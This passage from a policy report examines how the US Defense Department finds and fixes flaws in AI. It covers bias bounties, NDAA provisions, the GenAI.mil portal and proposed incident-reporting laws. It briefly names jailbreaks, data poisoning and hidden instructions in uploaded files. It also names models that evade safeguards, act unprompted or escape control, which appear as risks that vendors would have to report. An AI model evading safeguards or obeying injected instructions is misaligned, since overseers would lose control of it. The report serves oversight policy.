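The military used foundation models far more widely after the bounties. In December 2025 the DoD opened GenAI.mil, a portal meant to give more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI, starting with Google's Gemini. On August 31, 2026, the DoD added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). A dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons kept Anthropic's Claude off the portal.

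These are the kind of models that section 1542 describes, and the DoD uses them daily. There is no public record of a bounty on any of them, for either security flaws or bias. David Jin, who led the GenAI.mil rollout, had earlier developed the department's approach to evaluating language models as head of the CDAO's AI assessment and assurance division, so the DoD has probably tested these models internally. But a bounty would add testers who do not work for the DoD or the vendor.

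The DoD cleared all three products for Impact Level 5, which allows them to handle sensitive unclassified information. The clearance covers the security of the cloud systems that store and process the data, not whether a model will resist hidden instructions in an uploaded file or treat two equally qualified candidates for promotion alike. ChatGPT's military version accepts files and lets staff build custom assistants for repeated tasks, so both problems could arise in routine office work.

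A bounty on these products would be harder to arrange than the one in 2024. Members of the public cannot log on to GenAI.mil, and the models belong to companies whose permission the DoD might need. The DoD might get around the access problem by following the first bias bounty, in which entrants worked on made-up tasks in a separate chat window and never used a military network. It could offer vetted researchers a similar copy of the portal with no real data in it, if its contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI allow it.

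## What other duties to find flaws in military AI has Congress imposed?

Even without a bounty, the DoD has legal duties to look for flaws in models like those on GenAI.mil. The FY2024 act that created the bounty also ordered a study of AI vulnerabilities and a process for withdrawing AI that fails its tests. The FY2026 act added rules on AI security and model assessment. Two proposals from 2026 would also require reporting of AI failures, but neither was law in early December 2026. Section numbers restart with each year's act, so section 1542 of the FY2026 act concerns reviews of Cyber Command's budget, not bounties.

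### The other provisions of the FY2024 act

Section 1545 gave the Secretary of Defense until December 22, 2024, to complete a study of military applications that use AI. According to the text in AGORA, the study was to cover weaknesses in "privacy, security, and accuracy", not only security bugs. It had to assess whether the DoD's testing and auditing of individual foundation models was adequate. It also had to consider behavior that emerges when several AI systems interact or when a system acts more independently, which a bounty hunter testing a single chatbot would probably miss.

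The CDAO's head had to give Congress an interim briefing on the study by June 19, 2024, the same day the bounty program was due. The Secretary then had to send the defense committees an unclassified final report, with a classified annex if necessary. Congress required more reporting on the study than on the bounty program, but it did not require the DoD to fix any flaws the study found.

Section 1544(b) does require repairs. The CDAO's head selects a testing framework that puts the DoD's responsible AI principles into practice, and the DoD assesses whether an AI technology complies. If the technology fails, the DoD must report the failure and fix it. If the fix doesn't work, the DoD must stop using the technology until it can solve the problem. The Secretary had to "develop and implement" this process by April 20, 2024, whereas implementing the bounty was optional. The process also covers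 any AI the DoD uses, including the image classifiers that fall outside the bounty.

The provision still has gaps. It sets no schedule for assessments and doesn't specify who receives the report on a failed system. It applies to technology "used by" the DoD, so a model still under consideration might not be assessed until the department starts using it. The officer who promotes AI in the department also chooses the standard that AI must meet.

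Section 1543, which has less to do with flaws, ordered a prize competition for tools that detect AI-generated content or watermark it by embedding data that shows an AI made it. Like a bounty, the competition offered outsiders money, but for building tools rather than finding flaws in the DoD's models. The authority to run it expired at the end of 2025.

### What the FY2026 act added

Section 1512 of the defense act of December 2025 requires a cybersecurity and governance policy for all AI and machine learning systems the DoD uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The policy must address data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. A summary by the law firm WilmerHale,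 *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, gives the deadline as 180 days after enactment, or mid-June 2026, and adds that the policy must provide for continuous monitoring and incident reporting.

Section 1513 mandates security standards for the AI the DoD buys. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) explains that these standards will become requirements in all relevant procurement contracts. That binds vendors more firmly than the bounty's loosely worded contracts clause does.

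Section 1533 directs the Secretary to set up a team from several parts of the department, by June 2026 according to WilmerHale. The team has until June 2027 to complete a framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures and compliance with ethical principles, as well as security requirements, and the DoD is to apply it to all its major AI systems. Section 1533 overlaps with section 1544(b) of the FY2024 act, which had required an assessment process by April 2024. Congress may have doubted that the earlier process was working, or it may have wanted more offices involved.

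Two smaller provisions also concern the search for flaws. Section 1507 requires the Secretary to give Congress a certification before eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational tests. Section 6603 calls for AI testing standards that evaluate fairness, among other qualities, but it applies to the intelligence agencies, so it would not help a military hospital.

How strictly the Pentagon will apply these requirements is uncertain. Kraus points to its AI Acceleration Strategy, under which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how well an AI system does what people intend). The strategy also created a "Barrier Removal Board" to remove whatever slows adoption. Kraus therefore thinks the assessment framework could turn out less focused on safety than its text suggests, but sees the Pentagon and Congress in agreement on cybersecurity.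 If that is right, the Pentagon is more likely to strictly apply the security rules in sections 1512 and 1513 than the ethical part of section 1533, where a check for bias would most naturally go.

### The incident reporting program proposed for FY2027

The House's defense bill for fiscal year 2027, H.R. 8800, would create a central program for reporting AI failures across the DoD. The House Armed Services Committee released the draft, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in late May 2026. No federal program yet monitors AI incidents and vulnerabilities comprehensively, according to the law firm Wiley in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026).

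The draft's broad definition of an incident includes an event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside approved guardrails or materially degrades a mission's performance. A near miss also counts if the system's behavior could foreseeably have caused significant harm. A vulnerability can be either a weakness that an attacker could exploit or a "systemic issue."

The Secretary would have to require prompt reporting to a designated official, who would sort reports by whether they needed a response across the department, within one program or locally. For a department-wide problem, the official would have to require a written corrective action plan and confirmation that any mitigation in it was in place "before continued operational use". For a program-level problem, the official would coordinate whatever response the Secretary considered appropriate. The draft prescribes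 no response to a local problem, so how the official sorted a report would largely determine what was done about the flaw.

Service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors could report in good faith through a protected channel. Outside researchers are not included, nor are patients, many of whom are relatives of service members. The DoD could not punish someone "on the basis of that report alone", which may protect contractors less than they would hope, according to Wiley's analysis. Wiley also finds it unclear who would have to report. Congress would receive an annual unclassified report from 2027 through 2031 covering the number of reports, the main trends and the corrective actions taken, whereas the bounty came with a single briefing.

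Another section of the same draft, by contrast, would have the CDAO set up a framework for putting new AI systems on the department's platforms within 30 days of their public release. The framework would include adversarial testing, but a bounty like the CDAO's first bias bounty, which ran for at least 29 days, could hardly finish before the system went into service. The draft ties the framework to section 1544 of the FY2024 act and sections 1512 and 1513 of the FY2026 act, but doesn't mention the bounty.

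The House passed the bill on July 22 by 216 to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), after a rule that allowed debate on 320 floor amendments, so the final House wording may differ from the May draft. On July 14, the Senate had voted 50 to 46 on moving toward debate of its own version, short of the 60 votes needed. Senate Democrats objected to the war with Iran and to the growth in defense spending, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's. Congress was still working on the bill in early December. The reporting program could still become law, but the negotiators could also rewrite or drop it.

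### The Senate bill on frontier AI contractors

In October 2026, Republican Jim Banks of Indiana and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand of New York proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, which would put the duty to report on the companies that sell the DoD its most advanced models. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Secretary would have 180 days to issue regulations for companies with DoD AI deals worth $100 million or more. Those companies would have to disclose who has access to a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that determine its behavior), any theft or sabotage, and any case in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting.

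They would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate. Companies would have to report a national security incident, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. They would have to report a material vulnerability or worrying behavior in a model within seven days of discovering that the problem was material.

The sponsors gave Vincent different reasons for the bill. Gillibrand warned of powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails", while Banks spoke of insider threats and adversaries stealing technology. The bill's title and much of its content fit Banks's concern better. There is no public record of further action on the bill.

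The table sets the main instruments beside the bounty.

| Instrument | Status | Who looks for flaws | Systems | Duty to report | Duty to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty, FY2024 section 1542 | Law; running it is optional | Paid outsiders | Foundation models the DoD is adopting | One briefing to Congress | None |
| Study, FY2024 section 1545 | Law | The DoD | Military applications of AI | Interim briefing and final report | None |
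| Assessment process, FY2024 section 1544(b) | Law | The DoD | Any AI the DoD uses | Report failed systems; one briefing to Congress | Remediate, or stop use |
| Security policy, FY2026 section 1512 | Law | The DoD | All AI the DoD uses | Incident reporting under the policy | Depends on the policy |
| Model assessment, FY2026 section 1533 | Law | The DoD | Major AI systems | Depends on the framework | Depends on the framework |
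| Incident reporting, H.R. 8800 | Proposal | Staff and contractors | AI across the DoD | Prompt reports; annual report to Congress | Corrective plan for department-wide problems |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Proposal | Large AI vendors | Their own frontier models | Within 72 hours or seven days | Not clear |

### One flaw, three routes

Suppose a clinician at a military hospital notices that a chatbot recommends urgent tests more often for men with chest pain than for women with the same symptoms. The clinician has seen perhaps a dozen cases and can't be sure that sex explains the difference.

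In a bounty, a researcher could test this suspicion by writing pairs of invented cases that differed only in the patient's sex and running each pair several times. If the chatbot recommended urgent tests for 90 of 100 men and 70 of their 100 female counterparts, reviewers could repeat the experiment and pay for the finding. But this would happen only if a bounty was open, its rules covered bias and someone thought to look at chest pain. Under rules limited to security flaws, reviewers would reject the report. Even if the DoD paid for the finding, section 1542 would not require it to change the chatbot.

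The assessment process can remove the chatbot from use, but the clinician has no obvious way to start it. Section 1544(b) requires the DoD to tell end users about the process, but not to accept complaints from them. If assessors did examine the chatbot, the result would depend on whether their framework compared advice across groups of patients. A framework that measured only average accuracy might pass it, because good advice for men would hide worse advice for women. If the chatbot failed, the DoD would have to repair or withdraw it.

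The proposed reporting program would suit the clinician best. A single report would be enough, without proof of a pattern. Sending a woman home with an undiagnosed heart attack would be a harm, and the underlying tendency would plausibly be a "systemic issue" that creates a safety risk. The official could ask for the chatbot's logs and check whether other hospitals had seen the same thing. The DoD would need a corrective plan if the official decided the problem was department-wide. But if the official treated it as one hospital's problem, the chatbot could keep giving the same advice elsewhere.

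The Banks–Gillibrand bill would probably add little here. It might require a large vendor to report the flaw as a material vulnerability, but it focuses on security and on models that escape control. It would impose no duty on a vendor with a smaller contract.

### Paying outsiders or relying on internal duties

The best argument for paying outsiders is that they gain from finding a flaw and lose nothing if it delays a launch. DoD staff work in a department that has set up a board to remove obstacles to AI, and a vendor's staff have a product to sell. Outsiders also look for problems nobody has listed. An assessment framework covers the failures its writers anticipated, and an incident report usually arrives after someone has seen the system fail. Bias is particularly easy to miss in daily use because each answer can look reasonable until it is compared with others.

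Standing duties can cover more than bounties, including classified systems and models that change after a contest closes. DoD staff can see logs and know how a unit uses a tool, and the vendor may be the only one who knows that someone has stolen a model's weights. Standing duties can also come with the power to order repairs. But they depend on candor, and the reporting program could discourage some of it. Wiley's analysis suggests that contractors may hesitate to share unfinished models with the government if they have to report every weakness.

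The assessment process and the proposed reporting program are better than the bounty at getting flaws fixed because both attach consequences to a finding, but neither replaces the bounty's search by outsiders. The DoD could send a bounty's confirmed findings into the section 1544(b) assessment process without a new law. If Congress passed H.R. 8800's reporting program as drafted, a serious flaw found through a bounty would very likely count as a vulnerability that the department had to report and sort.
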